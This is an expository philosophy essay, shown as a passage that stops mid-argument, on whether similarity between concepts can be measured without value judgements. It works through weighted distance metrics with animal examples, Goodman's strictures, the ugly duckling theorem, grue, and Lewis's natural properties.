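# Can similarity between concepts be measured without value judgements?

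## What a similarity metric over concepts is, and where values could enter it

A similarity measure is any rule that assigns a degree of likeness to a pair of things. The things may be objects, such as two apples, or concepts, such as "river" and "canal". Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such a rule records a fact about the world, records a fact about how human minds work, or depends on someone's prior decision about what matters.

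Several fields need these measures. Psychologists use similarity to explain much of thinking. *What makes for conceptual similarity?* (Savić and Sample, 2017) gives the example of a person who recognises an unfamiliar apple, expects it to be sweet and decides what to do with it because it resembles things the person already knows. Taxonomists use similarity to group organisms or diseases. Ontology builders, who write formal inventories of concepts for computers, use it to match inventories and to help people search. *The semantics of similarity in geographic information retrieval* (Janowicz, Raubal and Kuhn, 2011) describes a search page for a directory of places, where a user who enters "Stream" sees "River" as the most similar type and less similar types in smaller print. In AI, many standard methods start from a distance between cases. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, predicts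 the label of a new case from the labels of the stored cases most like it.

### From likeness to distance

Most formal work measures unlikeness, as a distance, and lets a small distance stand for high similarity. A metric is a distance that obeys strict rules. Ontañón (2020), in *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data*, gives the standard axioms, which must hold for any things x, y and z:

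- d(x, y) ≥ 0. No distance is negative.
- d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same thing.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x). The distance is the same in both directions.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. This is the triangle inequality.

Many useful similarity measures break one of these rules, sometimes on purpose. A search engine, for example, may benefit from a measure that isn't symmetric. Someone who searches a database for bodies of water will accept a river, so a designer may give that pair the top score. The designer may score the same pair lower when someone searches for rivers, because that person may not accept just any body of water.

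One simple metric, the weighted city-block distance, is enough to show most of what is at stake:

d(x, y) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here i runs over the respects, which are the features or dimensions on which someone compares the two things. The scores of x and y on respect i are xᵢ and yᵢ, and the positive weight wᵢ sets how much that respect counts. The distance is the sum of the differences on each respect, each multiplied by its weight. The name comes from walking a street grid, where the length of a trip is the number of blocks east plus the number of blocks north.

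Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formal Ways for Measuring Relations between Concepts in Conceptual Spaces*, use a more general version of the formula for conceptual spaces, a geometric model in which things are points and concepts are regions. They group dimensions that belong together, such as hue, saturation and brightness, and measure the distance between two things within each group. They then multiply each distance by a weight for its group and add the results. With one dimension in each group, their formula reduces to the one above, apart from the scale of the weights. They convert the total distance d into similarity with e^(−c·d), where the constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

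### A dolphin, a tuna and a cow

Score three animals on two yes/no respects, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | Lives in water | Gives milk |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1 | 1 |
| Tuna | 1 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 1 |

If living in water has a weight of 0.7 and giving milk has a weight of 0.3, the dolphin is nearer to the tuna than to the cow. The dolphin and the tuna differ only in giving milk, so the distance between them is 0.3. The dolphin and the cow differ only in living in water, so the distance between them is 0.7. Swapping the weights swaps the distances, which puts the dolphin nearer to the cow even though the animals haven't changed.

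Both weightings satisfy the metric axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one result over the other. Under either weighting, the tuna and the cow are 1 apart, the dolphin's distances to them add up to 1, and all the distances are symmetric.

A porpoise also lives in water and gives milk, so its distance from the dolphin is zero although it is a different animal. Strictly, then, the formula is a metric over rows of scores, not over animals. Anyone who wants to distinguish dolphins from porpoises has to add a respect in which they differ.

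### Five places where a value could enter

Janowicz and colleagues divide the construction of a similarity measure into seven steps, from naming the intended users to interpreting the final number. In the dolphin case, those steps reduce to five decisions: which items to compare, in which respects, with what weights, by what formula, and how similar two items must be to count as the same kind.

The choice of items can settle the result. "The dolphin is most like the tuna" means only that the tuna is the closest animal on the list. Some measures also compute their weights from the list. Janowicz and colleagues describe one such measure, by Rodríguez and Egenhofer, which has a "variability" setting that gives more weight to features few of the items share. Suppose we apply this setting to the dolphin example, treating each respect as a separate feature type. With three animals, two live in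 water and two give milk, so the weights are equal and the dolphin is as near to the tuna as to the cow. If we add a trout and a shark, four of the five animals live in water and only two give milk, so the weights become 0.25 for water and 0.75 for milk, and the dolphin moves nearer the cow. If we add a sheep and a goat instead of the two fish, it moves nearer the tuna. The measure also has a "commonality" setting, which gives more weight to widespread features on the assumption that a user's choice of domain indicates what is relevant. That setting reverses both results. In each case, someone's choice of animals and setting determines the weights, even though no one enters them directly.

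The choice of respects affects similarity more directly. If every respect has the same weight, adding "has fins" to the list means the dolphin differs from the tuna on one respect in three and from the cow on two. Adding "breathes air" instead makes the dolphin more similar to the cow. In Savić and Sample's everyday example, a letter resembles an email because both carry a message to someone, and it resembles a diary because both consist of paper that people write on. How an author describes the respects matters too, because listing "gives milk" and "suckles its young" separately counts nearly the same fact twice, which amounts to doubling its weight.

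Values can enter most visibly through the weights, which few theorists treat as fixed. In the earlier *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017), they vary with the context. A programmer can also fit the weights to data instead of picking them by hand. Ontañón describes using labelled examples to adjust the distance to the task, so that variables irrelevant to the prediction drop out. The weights then depend on which labels were chosen. Labels that record which animals end up in a tuna net will raise the weight of living in water, while labels that record which animals are warm-blooded will raise the weight of giving milk.

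Two distance formulas can rank the same pairs differently, even with the same respects and weights. Suppose there are two respects, each with a weight of 0.5. One pair of things differs by 0.5 on both respects, and another pair differs by 0.9 on one respect and not at all on the other. The city-block distance is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second, so the second pair is closer. The weighted Euclidean distance, which squares the differences before adding them and then takes the root, is 0.5 for the first pair and about 0.64 for the second, so the first pair is closer. The rankings differ because squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones.

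Formulas also differ in how they treat features that both things lack. The Jaccard index, a common measure for lists of features, divides the number of features two things share by the number that at least one of them has, so it ignores features that both lack. With the original weights, the city-block distance is 0.7 from a tuna to a hen and 1 from a tuna to a cow, because neither the tuna nor the hen gives milk. The Jaccard index gives both pairs a similarity of zero. Janowicz and colleagues hold that such design decisions are "driven by the application and not by a generic law of similarity".

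The last choice is the cut-off, the distance below which two animals count as the same kind. With the original weights and a cut-off of 0.5, the dolphin and the tuna form one kind and the cow stands alone. If the cut-off is 0.8, the dolphin is the same kind as both the tuna and the cow, but the tuna and the cow are still different kinds. A taxonomist who wants groups that don't overlap must therefore also choose one of several rules for joining them. Janowicz and colleagues point out that a similarity score of 0.7 is not necessarily a good match if the worst match in the database scores 0.65 and the best 0.9. They think the right threshold depends on the application and the context.

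### From things to concepts

The example treated "dolphin" as a single point, although individual dolphins differ from one another. A similarity measure can compare individual things, such as two animals, or concepts, such as "dolphin" and "tuna" or "fish" and "livestock". People usually build a measure of similarity between concepts from a measure of similarity between individual things.

Bechberger and Kühnberger do this by giving each concept a core region of clear cases. A thing's degree of membership in the concept is its similarity to the nearest point of the core. If the core of "fish" contains only the tuna's row of scores and c is 1, the dolphin belongs to "fish" to degree e^(−0.3), about 0.74, with the original weights. With the weights swapped, it belongs to degree e^(−0.7), about 0.50. So the weights affect the edge of the concept as well as the order of the animals. Concepts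 with sizes and edges can also be compared with each other. To measure how far one concept falls inside another, Bechberger and Kühnberger divide the size of the overlap by the size of the first concept. "Granny Smith" falls wholly inside "apple", while "apple" falls only partly inside "Granny Smith".

A cruder method treats a concept as a list of its members, which requires a new decision about how to turn the distances between members into one distance between concepts. Suppose "sea animal" contains the dolphin and the tuna, and "livestock" contains only the cow. Under the original weights, the distance between the two concepts is 0.7 using the closest members, 1 using the farthest, and 0.85 using the average.

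Some measures ignore concepts' members and compare their places in a hierarchy. The oldest such rule in Ontañón's survey counts the steps from each concept up to the nearest heading they share. If "dolphin" and "cow" are under "mammal", "tuna" is under "fish", and both headings are under "vertebrate", the dolphin is two steps from the cow and four from the tuna. The calculation uses no weights, but whoever drew the tree had already decided to group the animals by whether they produce milk rather than by whether they live in water.

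What follows concerns similarity between different concepts, such as "apple" and "pear". Whether your concept of an apple resembles mine closely enough for us to understand each other is a separate question. Savić and Sample also set it aside, because cognitive psychology mostly studies how concepts relate within one mind.

### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

"Value" covers two kinds of standard in this debate. Epistemic values are standards for good knowledge, such as predictive accuracy, scope, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with accepted theories. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical standards, such as justice, equality and the conservation of nature. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*.

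Even epistemic values require judgement. A scientist fitting a curve to data often has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, because a complicated curve may pass close to every point while a simple one misses some. Most philosophers regard this as harmless. Koskinen writes in *Values and Objectivity*, a survey of the debate, that no defender of value-free science has ever claimed that epistemic values threaten it. So when people call a taxonomy "value-free", they normally mean that it doesn't depend on non-epistemic values.

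In the dolphin example, a zoologist might give milk a weight of 0.7 for an epistemic reason, which is that animals that give milk also tend to share lungs, hair and warm blood, so the weight supports good predictions. A legislator might choose the same 0.7 for a moral reason, because he wants a law to protect animals that nurse their young. The two get identical distances, so nobody could tell from the numbers who had set the weights. A fisheries manager might weight water heavily to predict what a net will catch. Her reason is harder to classify because accuracy is an epistemic standard, but she cares about nets because of her job, and philosophers dispute whether such a purpose counts as a value.

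The distinction between the two sorts of value is itself disputed. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a preference for simple theories can have political roots, in which case simplicity is not purely epistemic. On her view, an instruction for measuring similarity such as "use the fewest respects that predict well" may not be neutral, even though it sounds neutral.

### Three senses of "objective"

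People who want a measure without value judgements often ask for an "objective" one. The word has at least three meanings that matter here.

In one sense, a claim is objective if it holds independently of anyone's mind. The philosopher Bernard Williams called a description of the world in these terms the "absolute conception". The 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates the idea with two people who disagree over whether a patch is green or brown. An instrument shows that the patch emits light at 510 nanometres, whatever either of them sees. Similarity would be objective in this sense if the dolphin were nearer the cow even if nobody had ever compared them.

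A measure can also be objective in the sense that competent observers, each using their own judgement, agree on it. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, calls this concordant objectivity. She notes that the observers may agree because they hold the same values, which lead them all to overlook the same thing, and that somebody has to decide who counts as competent.

Douglas also describes procedural objectivity, where anyone who follows the stated steps gets the same result. Her example is a multiple-choice test, to which every grader gives the same mark once the answer key exists.

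Douglas distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and argues that none of them reduces to another. She leaves out mind-independence because she sees no way, so far, to check whether a piece of knowledge is independent of every human knower. Those who think the world fixes similarity would reply that a fact can exist even if we have no way to check it.

One of these senses can apply without the others. The dolphin formula is reproducible by a stated procedure, since anyone with the table and the weights will get 0.3 and 0.7, but it is not shared if zoologists and fishermen would pick different weights. People might agree that a dolphin looks more like a tuna than a cow, even if none of them could write down the rule they used. And the dolphin's ancestry could make it closer to the cow, as a fact independent of minds, even if all of those people thought it was a fish.

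Reproducibility is the easiest of the three to achieve, and Douglas warns against reading too much into it. A fixed procedure removes the judgement of the person who applies it, but its inputs and thresholds can still reflect the values of the people who designed it. Two agencies could publish opposite weights for living in water and producing milk, and each would get its own answer about the dolphin every time.

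## The argument that similarity means nothing until someone chooses the respects

The two agencies' disagreement is an example of a general problem, according to the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. His essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) argues that "x is similar to y" is an unfinished statement, like "x is to the left of", until someone says in what respect. Goodman also thought that once someone names the respect, the word "similar" adds almost nothing.

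### Goodman's strictures

Most of Goodman's strictures criticise a way that philosophers had used similarity. He rejects the view that a picture represents its subject by resembling it, because one dime closely resembles another without being a picture of it. He also denies that resemblance makes two marks the same letter, since a small "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". Two runs of an experiment always differ somehow, and Goodman points out that scientists need at least part of a theory to tell whether the second run repeats the first.

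Goodman treats prediction in the same way. He grants the assumption, often said to underlie science, that the future will be like the past, but he thinks it useless. Suppose a scientist plots pressure against volume, and all the dots so far fall on a straight line. A new dot on the line would be like the earlier ones, but so would a dot far above it, because some curve passes through that dot and all the earlier ones. The future will resemble the past in some way whatever happens, so the assumption doesn't favour any prediction over another. Goodman suspects that habits of prediction instead supply some of the standards by which people call things similar.

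Goodman also objects to defining a property as whatever a group of mutually similar things share. He imagines three discs. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Someone who knew only which pairs were alike would wrongly infer that all three shared a property.

Goodman's last stricture bears most directly on measurement, because in it he argues that every pair of things shares the same number of properties. If so, counting shared properties can't show whether a dolphin is more like a cow or a tuna. Counting is the natural compromise between requiring one shared property, which would make everything similar to everything else, and requiring all properties to be shared, which would make no two things similar. But Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so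 the members of any collection, however odd, share the property of belonging to it. In a universe of n things, every pair then shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties.

Goodman considers adding up the importance of the shared properties instead of counting them, which would amount to weighting the properties. He objects that importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about how heavy they are and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them. Each would group the same bags differently. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike, but to a thirsty person the first and third are most alike.

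Goodman concludes more from these examples than they prove. They show that people weight properties differently, but one of the weightings could still be right. Two people on a beach may disagree about which of two ships is nearer, even if one ship is in fact nearer. The counting argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

### "Similar" as a blank to fill in

Goodman compares similarity with motion. "The train is moving" is incomplete until someone adds a frame of reference, such as "relative to the platform". Adding a respect to "the two bags are similar" instead makes the word "similar" redundant, because "the two bags are similar in that both are red" means only that both are red. He concludes that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled".

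The argument is strongest for properties that a thing either has or lacks, and weaker for properties that vary by degree. Someone who calls two bags similar in weight uses "similar" to mean that the difference is small, not that the bags weigh the same.

Goodman anticipates this objection with the example of musical pitch. Notes can be ordered by how close their frequencies are, but middle C arguably resembles the C an octave above it more than the D next to it. So even a single respect, such as pitch, can leave open which ordering to use.

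Some psychologists map colours or sounds by asking people to compare them. He accepts that if many methods produce nearly the same map, closeness on the map can serve as a standard measure of similarity under laboratory conditions. But he doubts that anyone can check the map against everyday judgements, because nobody can hold everyday conditions steady, and he thinks the experiments create a measure more than they discover one. Reliable separate maps of colour and shape also wouldn't determine how to combine the two into one score for whole objects.

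### The ugly duckling theorem

Goodman states his count without a full proof. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a closely related result, which can be proved with a little counting. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar to each other as two swans are.

There are 2^n possible classes of n different objects, including the empty class and the class of all n, because each object can either belong to a class or not.

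Now pick any two of the objects, x and y.

- Both belong to 2^(n−2) classes. The answers for x and y are fixed at yes, and the other n − 2 objects can each go either way.
- Both fall outside another 2^(n−2) classes, by the same reasoning with both answers fixed at no.
- The remaining classes separate them. There are 2^(n−2) that contain only x and 2^(n−2) that contain only y.

So x and y agree on 2^(n−2) + 2^(n−2) = 2^(n−1) classes, which is half of the total. The calculation assumes only that x and y are different objects, so every pair of different objects agrees on the same number of classes.

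For the dolphin, the tuna and the cow, n = 3 and there are eight classes.

| Class | Dolphin and tuna | Dolphin and cow | Tuna and cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | both out | both out | both out |
| Dolphin | split | split | both out |
| Tuna | split | both out | split |
| Cow | both out | split | split |
| Dolphin, tuna | both in | split | split |
| Dolphin, cow | split | both in | split |
| Tuna, cow | split | split | both in |
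| All three | both in | both in | both in |

Each column has two "both in" entries, two "both out" entries and four "split" entries. Goodman leaves out the empty class, since nothing belongs to it, so he would count seven properties here, and every pair would still share two of them.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Ben Blumson applies the proof to predicates rather than properties, which avoids the objection that "belonging to the class of the tuna and the cow" isn't a property in any ordinary sense. A predicate is a phrase such as "is white" that is true of some things and false of others. Blumson includes every predicate that can be built from others with "and", "or" and "not".

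One of his illustrations is a die, which can land in six ways. There is one predicate for each set of results, so there are 2^6 = 64 predicates. A two and a four share 16 of these, including "lands on an even number". A two and a five also share 16, including "lands on a prime number". In each pair, each result also satisfies 16 predicates that the other doesn't. The Jaccard index is therefore 16/48, or one third, for any two different results.

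The die has only 64 predicates, and they are enough to make every pair equally similar. As Blumson points out, this finite case shows that the strange conclusion does not depend on infinity, even though real things have endlessly many properties and comparing infinite totals can produce paradoxes.

### How weights can produce any ordering

In the theorem, every class counts equally. Suppose instead that each class has a weight, and that the similarity of two animals is the total weight of the classes to which both belong. If only the two-member classes have any weight, the similarity of the dolphin and the tuna is the weight of the class containing just those two. Weights of 0.6 for dolphin and tuna, 0.3 for dolphin and cow, and 0.1 for tuna and cow then make the dolphin most like the tuna. However many objects there are, each pair has its own two-member class, so the weights can be chosen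 to reproduce any table of similarities, even a random one.

The dolphin formula from the previous section is also a weighting of classes. Among these three animals, the class "lives in water" contains the dolphin and the tuna, and the class "gives milk" contains the dolphin and the cow. The city-block distance between two animals is the sum of the weights of the classes that contain only one of them. Giving those two classes weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other six zero, produces the same distances as the formula. Leaving a respect off the list therefore gives it a weight of zero.

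Logic may limit the weights. Blumson argues that a specific property, such as living in water and giving milk, should count for at least as much as a broader property that it implies, such as living in water. For the three animals, this means a class should weigh at least as much as any larger class that contains it. But we can satisfy this rule by giving every one-member class the maximum weight and the class of all three no weight. The two-member classes can then have any weight up to the maximum. Since no two animals share a one-member class, we can still choose how similar each pair is.

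### Grue and the obvious properties

Goodman also argued against trying to avoid this trouble by leaving out silly classes and counting only obvious properties, such as being green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out his argument using emeralds.

A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and it is also grue because someone examined it before t. So the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

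Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say what is wrong with "grue". One obvious objection is that its definition mentions a time, while "green" needs no such definition. Goodman answers by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so in that language the definition of "green" would mention a time. The two languages translate into each other perfectly, so no rule of grammar or logic can single out "green" as the basic word.

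Speakers of the two languages would also disagree about similarity. If someone examines one green stone before t, and a second green stone and a blue one only after t, an English speaker would say that the two green stones match in colour. A speaker of the other language would match the first green stone with the blue one, because both are grue.

Goodman's solution is that "green" is better entrenched than "grue": people have used it in many more past predictions. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he prefers the one with the better entrenched words. This gives people a reason to keep using "green", but one based on human linguistic habits. If similarity depends on entrenched properties, it also depends on those habits.

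### Recoding three animals

The reversal doesn't require any reference to time. We can replace the cow with a hen, which neither lives in water nor gives milk, and call an animal "matched" if and only if it does both of these things or neither.

| | Lives in water | Gives milk | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuna | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we count differences on "lives in water" and "gives milk", the dolphin and the hen are farthest apart because they differ on both, while the tuna differs from each of them on only one. If we replace "gives milk" with "matched", meaning that an animal has both of those features or neither, the tuna and the hen are farthest apart, and the dolphin differs from each of them on only one.

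Changing the columns loses no information, because anyone who knows that the tuna lives in water and isn't matched can work out that it doesn't give milk. Changing the weights doesn't restore the old ordering. With "lives in water" and "matched" as the respects, the distance from the tuna to the hen is the sum of the other two distances, so it is the largest whatever positive weights we choose.

The remaining choice, "gives milk" and "matched", puts the dolphin and the tuna farthest apart. So each pair can be the least similar, depending on which two columns we use. If we use all three columns, every pair differs on exactly two, which is a small example of the ugly duckling theorem.

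Which properties count as compound depends on which ones we start with, so it doesn't help to object that "matched" is compound and "gives milk" is basic. Someone who started with "lives in water" and "matched" could treat "gives milk" as the compound. They would say that an animal gives milk if and only if both of the other properties apply to it or neither does. Blumson makes a similar point about negation. "Foreign" and "local" are each the negation of the other, so a rule against negative properties doesn't tell us which one to drop.

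"Grue" has the same structure as "matched". If every stone is either green or blue, a stone is grue exactly when "examined before t" and "green" are both true of it or both false of it. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) likewise treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of one kind of relativity that comes from logic and language.

Other formal rules for shortening the list don't help much. Blumson considers counting a property only if at least one thing has it. That removes many predicates, but none that are true of either thing being compared, so every pair still shares the same number. He also considers counting only the most specific predicates, each of which determines every other predicate a thing satisfies. Each thing then has exactly one property and two different things never share it, so every pair has a similarity of zero.

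### What the proof establishes

Blumson spells out the two further assumptions the theorem needs to imply that a raven is as similar to a writing desk as it is to a magpie. One is that every predicate corresponds to a property. The other is that the similarity of two things depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't. Blumson finds the conclusion absurd and infers that an assumption must be false.

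Philosophers disagree about whether to reject the assumption that every predicate corresponds to a property or the assumption that all properties count equally. Quine (1969) observes in *Natural Kinds* that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with the unpromising task of deciding what counts as a property. Blumson accepts that every predicate corresponds to a property but lets some properties count more than others. These responses differ little in practice, because excluding a property has the same effect on the measure as giving it a weight of zero.

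The mathematics proves that if similarity is a matter of shared properties, and every class or predicate counts equally, then all pairs of different things are equally similar. A measure based on shared properties can rank some pairs above others only if it gives properties unequal weights, and logic alone doesn't determine those weights.

The philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, whom Blumson quotes, draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that if any characteristic can count, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike, and that classifying organisms by overall similarity is therefore "hopeless". They are right about a classification in which every characteristic counts equally, but their argument does not rule out one with a well-supported set of weights.

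The ugly duckling theorem also doesn't show that the weights must be moral or political. Its premises include nothing about who sets the weights or why. A zoologist could choose the weights that best predict an animal's anatomy, which is an epistemic standard. A psychologist could estimate them from how people compare things. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, think that certain properties are objectively more natural than others, in which case the weights would be facts about the world. Each of these proposals may fail, but the theorem doesn't refute any of them. Goodman's examples involve practical purposes, such as flying a plane or finding something to drink. They show that a purpose can determine the weights, but they don't rule out other ways of setting them.

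### Decock and Douven's reply

The philosophers Lieven Decock and Igor Douven accept that similarity depends on context but deny that this makes it useless. They think Goodman's criticism damages an older model in which every comparison uses a single fixed space. Newer models, such as the psychologist Amos Tversky's and the conceptual spaces of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, let the context determine which respects apply and how much each one counts. Each context then has its own similarity scale, which determines how similar two things are in that context.

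For the pilot at the check-in desk, the relevant respect is weight, so two 20-kilogram bags are more alike than a 20-kilogram bag and an 8-kilogram bag. This comparison is true even though it is relative to a context, and a bystander can't refute it by pointing out that the 8-kilogram bag is the same colour as one of the 20-kilogram bags.

Decock and Douven also reject the assumptions behind Goodman's count. Goodman treats every set of things as a property and dismisses counting only important properties because importance varies with context. Decock and Douven reply that if variation with context is acceptable, the remaining task is to explain how a context makes some properties important, and they see no reason in principle why this should be impossible.

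Their account also helps answer the charge that "similar" becomes superfluous once someone names a respect. In a conceptual space, two things can be very close together but on opposite sides of a boundary. Suppose "green" and "blue" are the only colour properties in use, and one shirt falls just on the green side of the line and another just on the blue side. The shirts are similar in colour but share no colour property, so "similar in colour" can't simply mean that both are green or both are blue.

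Goodman concedes part of this. He says that relativity isn't a fatal fault, since motion is relative too and physicists still talk about it, and that statements of similarity remain "serviceable in the streets". He disagrees with Decock and Douven about whether a context-dependent notion is good enough for philosophy and science. Their case is stronger, at least for measurement, because a measure with stated respects and weights gives definite answers that other people can check.

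Their reply is less helpful to someone who doesn't know which context to use. The pilot has one job, which determines what he should compare. But a person who builds a taxonomy for zoologists, fishermen and legislators has several contexts, and the models of similarity provide no basis for deciding which should prevail.

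## The view that the world fixes which things are similar

Realists about similarity think that some respects matter more than others because of how the world is, regardless of who is asking. This is their answer to the taxonomist who can't decide which context should prevail. They can accept the ugly duckling theorem, which proves only that a useful measure needs unequal weights, and add that nature determines those weights.

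The best evidence for this view comes from the history of science. Khalidi gives two examples in *Naturalizing Kinds*. The botanist Linnaeus classified plants by their number of stamens and pistils. The philosopher John Stuart Mill objected that plants with the same number have little else in common, so the number predicts almost nothing else about them. How much it predicts did not depend on Linnaeus's choice to use it. In the second example, biologists introduced the word "vertebrate" for animals with a spinal column, but later came to think that common ancestry distinguished the group, which now includes some animals with no spine. It is hard to see why discoveries about ancestry should have changed the category if it had reflected only what biologists cared about.

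Khalidi admits that revising a category doesn't prove that it matches a real division, because scientists can also revise a category to fit a prejudice. He advises presuming that a settled scientific category does match a real division unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

### Quine on similarity in a mature science

Quine thinks that people are born with a sense of how similar things are, and that natural selection shaped it because it helped their ancestors to predict events. This sense gives great weight to colour ("Color is king in our innate quality space"), but he thinks colour has no such importance in the universe at large. As a science matures, its practitioners stop judging similarity by how things look and judge it by their theories instead. In Quine's view, things are then similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science"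 (reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, Evolving Thoughts, 2012).

Quine expects each science to define its own measure of similarity. Chemists will compare samples by their molecules, and biologists will compare organisms by how close and how numerous their common ancestors are or, better, by their common genes. Khalidi spells out the genetic version, in which one organism is more similar to a second than to a third if it shares more alleles, or gene variants, with the second. A biologist with this rule doesn't need the general word "similar". Quine and Goodman therefore agree that the word is dispensable, but Quine thinks science replaces it with something better.

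This view explains why a chemist should compare substances by their molecules rather than their colours, but not how to combine the measures of different sciences, since a count of molecules and a count of ancestors have no common scale. Even within biology, a count of alleles gives each one the same weight, whether or not it affects the animal's body.

### Lewis's natural properties

The American philosopher David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) presents a more general theory. Lewis accepts the premise that creates the problem in Goodman's argument, that every class of things is a property. He concedes that any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing like each other. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". But Lewis calls a small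 minority of them natural. On his view, sharing natural properties makes things resemble each other, and these properties are relevant to what things can cause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the example that being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Naturalness in this sense doesn't depend on whether people made the thing. People who believe in it think charge would still have been the more natural property if intelligent life had never existed.

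Naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are the perfectly natural ones, and a list of which things had which of them would describe the world completely. Lewis thinks being metallic may be natural only to some degree, because every metallic thing has one or another of a close-knit family of more basic properties.

Lewis leaves open what makes a property natural. One option is that things with a natural property literally share a component, which philosophers call a universal. Another is that some classes are natural and no further explanation exists. A third is to define natural properties by resemblance, but Goodman's three discs show a problem with this, since any two share a colour but no colour is common to all three. Lewis avoids the problem by using a relation that applies to many things at once, in which some things resemble one another and do not likewise resemble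 certain others. Any two of the discs resemble each other in colour in this way, but the three together don't. This approach assumes that resemblance is objective, so it gives a follower of Goodman no new reason to believe that it is.

The philosopher Alex Byrne draws a similar distinction between genuine and gerrymandered respects in which properties can be alike. With enough ingenuity, someone can invent respects in which blue is more like yellow than like purple, but Byrne says that in a genuine respect blue is more like purple. Almost everyone would agree, and would think that anyone who disagreed was making a mistake rather than expressing a different interest.

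Colours also show the limits of this reply, because ruling out silly respects can leave more than one sensible answer. Blumson (2019), in *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism*, contrasts two ways of arranging the hues. They form a circle when arranged by how they look, with red next to purple, but a line when arranged by wavelength, with red and purple at opposite ends. Blue is next to purple in both, so Byrne's comparison still holds. But whether red is like purple depends on which arrangement we use, and neither is gerrymandered.

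### How anyone would find the natural properties

Lewis gives physics the main role in identifying the perfectly natural properties, which perhaps include negative charge. In *Natural Properties*, Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne (2011) summarize his theory as saying that the right method for identifying them is empirical. On this view, nobody can give the full list until physicists have a final theory, and even then the properties on it would be far removed from properties such as being a dolphin.

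To extend naturalness to everyday properties, Lewis proposes that a property is more natural the shorter its definition is in terms of perfectly natural ones. To compare "gives milk" with "lives in water", a zoologist would have to define both in the vocabulary of fundamental physics and see which definition is shorter. No zoologist could do this in practice, and it may be impossible even in principle, because, as the philosopher Theodore Sider points out, many everyday properties may have only infinitely long definitions of this kind. If "green" and "grue" are both among them, they count as equally natural, and the theory loses the distinction that made it attractive.

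Lewis himself argues for natural properties on the grounds that they help him explain laws of nature, causation and the meanings of words, as well as resemblance. Physicists argue in a similar way for particles that nobody has seen, and the argument is as strong as the explanations are. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* challenges it by proposing systematic changes to Lewis's accounts so that they don't need perfectly natural properties. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, report that some philosophers have enthusiastically adopted Lewis's way of talking and that others think it has made metaphysics worse. Some of the sceptics believe that people who rank properties by naturalness are projecting human concerns onto the world.

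Even if naturalness exists, it might not keep values out of the measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that some moral realists, who think there are moral facts as objective as physical ones, may count goodness or permissibility among the perfectly natural properties. If they are right, a complete measure of similarity would include moral properties. The world would still fix which things are similar, but people would have to judge what is good to apply the measure.

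### Whether naturalness gives weights

Even if we had the list of natural properties, a similarity measure would also need a weight for each one, and Lewis himself doubted that there was a fact about what the weights should be. *Overall Similarity, Natural Properties, and Paraphrases* quotes him as saying that overall similarity is indeterminate in several ways, including which respects count at all and "the relative weights of the respects that do count". In the paper's example, a hippo's body is more like a pig's than a whale's, but whales are the hippo's closest living relatives, so a student of evolution may rank the two the other way round.

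*Overall Similarity* goes on to argue that Lewis can't keep this modest position together with the rest of his theory:

1. Carmine and vermilion are both reds, and azure is a blue. The property of being carmine or vermilion seems more natural than the property of being carmine or azure, although the two definitions are equally long.
2. So the naturalness of a compound property depends partly on how similar its components are.
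3. Lewis holds that degrees of naturalness are objective. The similarity between such components must then be objective too.
4. But Lewis translates talk about similar properties into talk about similar things. "Red is more like orange than like blue" becomes "some red thing is more like some orange thing than any red thing is like any blue thing".
5. The translated sentence is about how similar things are overall, so some facts about overall similarity don't depend on context.

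The argument is a problem for Lewis, who needed overall similarity to vary with context for other purposes. It is less useful for building a measure of similarity. Lewis never said how the similarity of properties determines their naturalness, and *Overall Similarity* offers its own principles as speculation. Those principles also only rank properties by naturalness, and a ranking of the respects in which things are similar doesn't determine a measure.

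To see why, suppose that "gives milk" is more natural than "lives in water", which is more natural than "has fins". Both rows of weights below follow that order.

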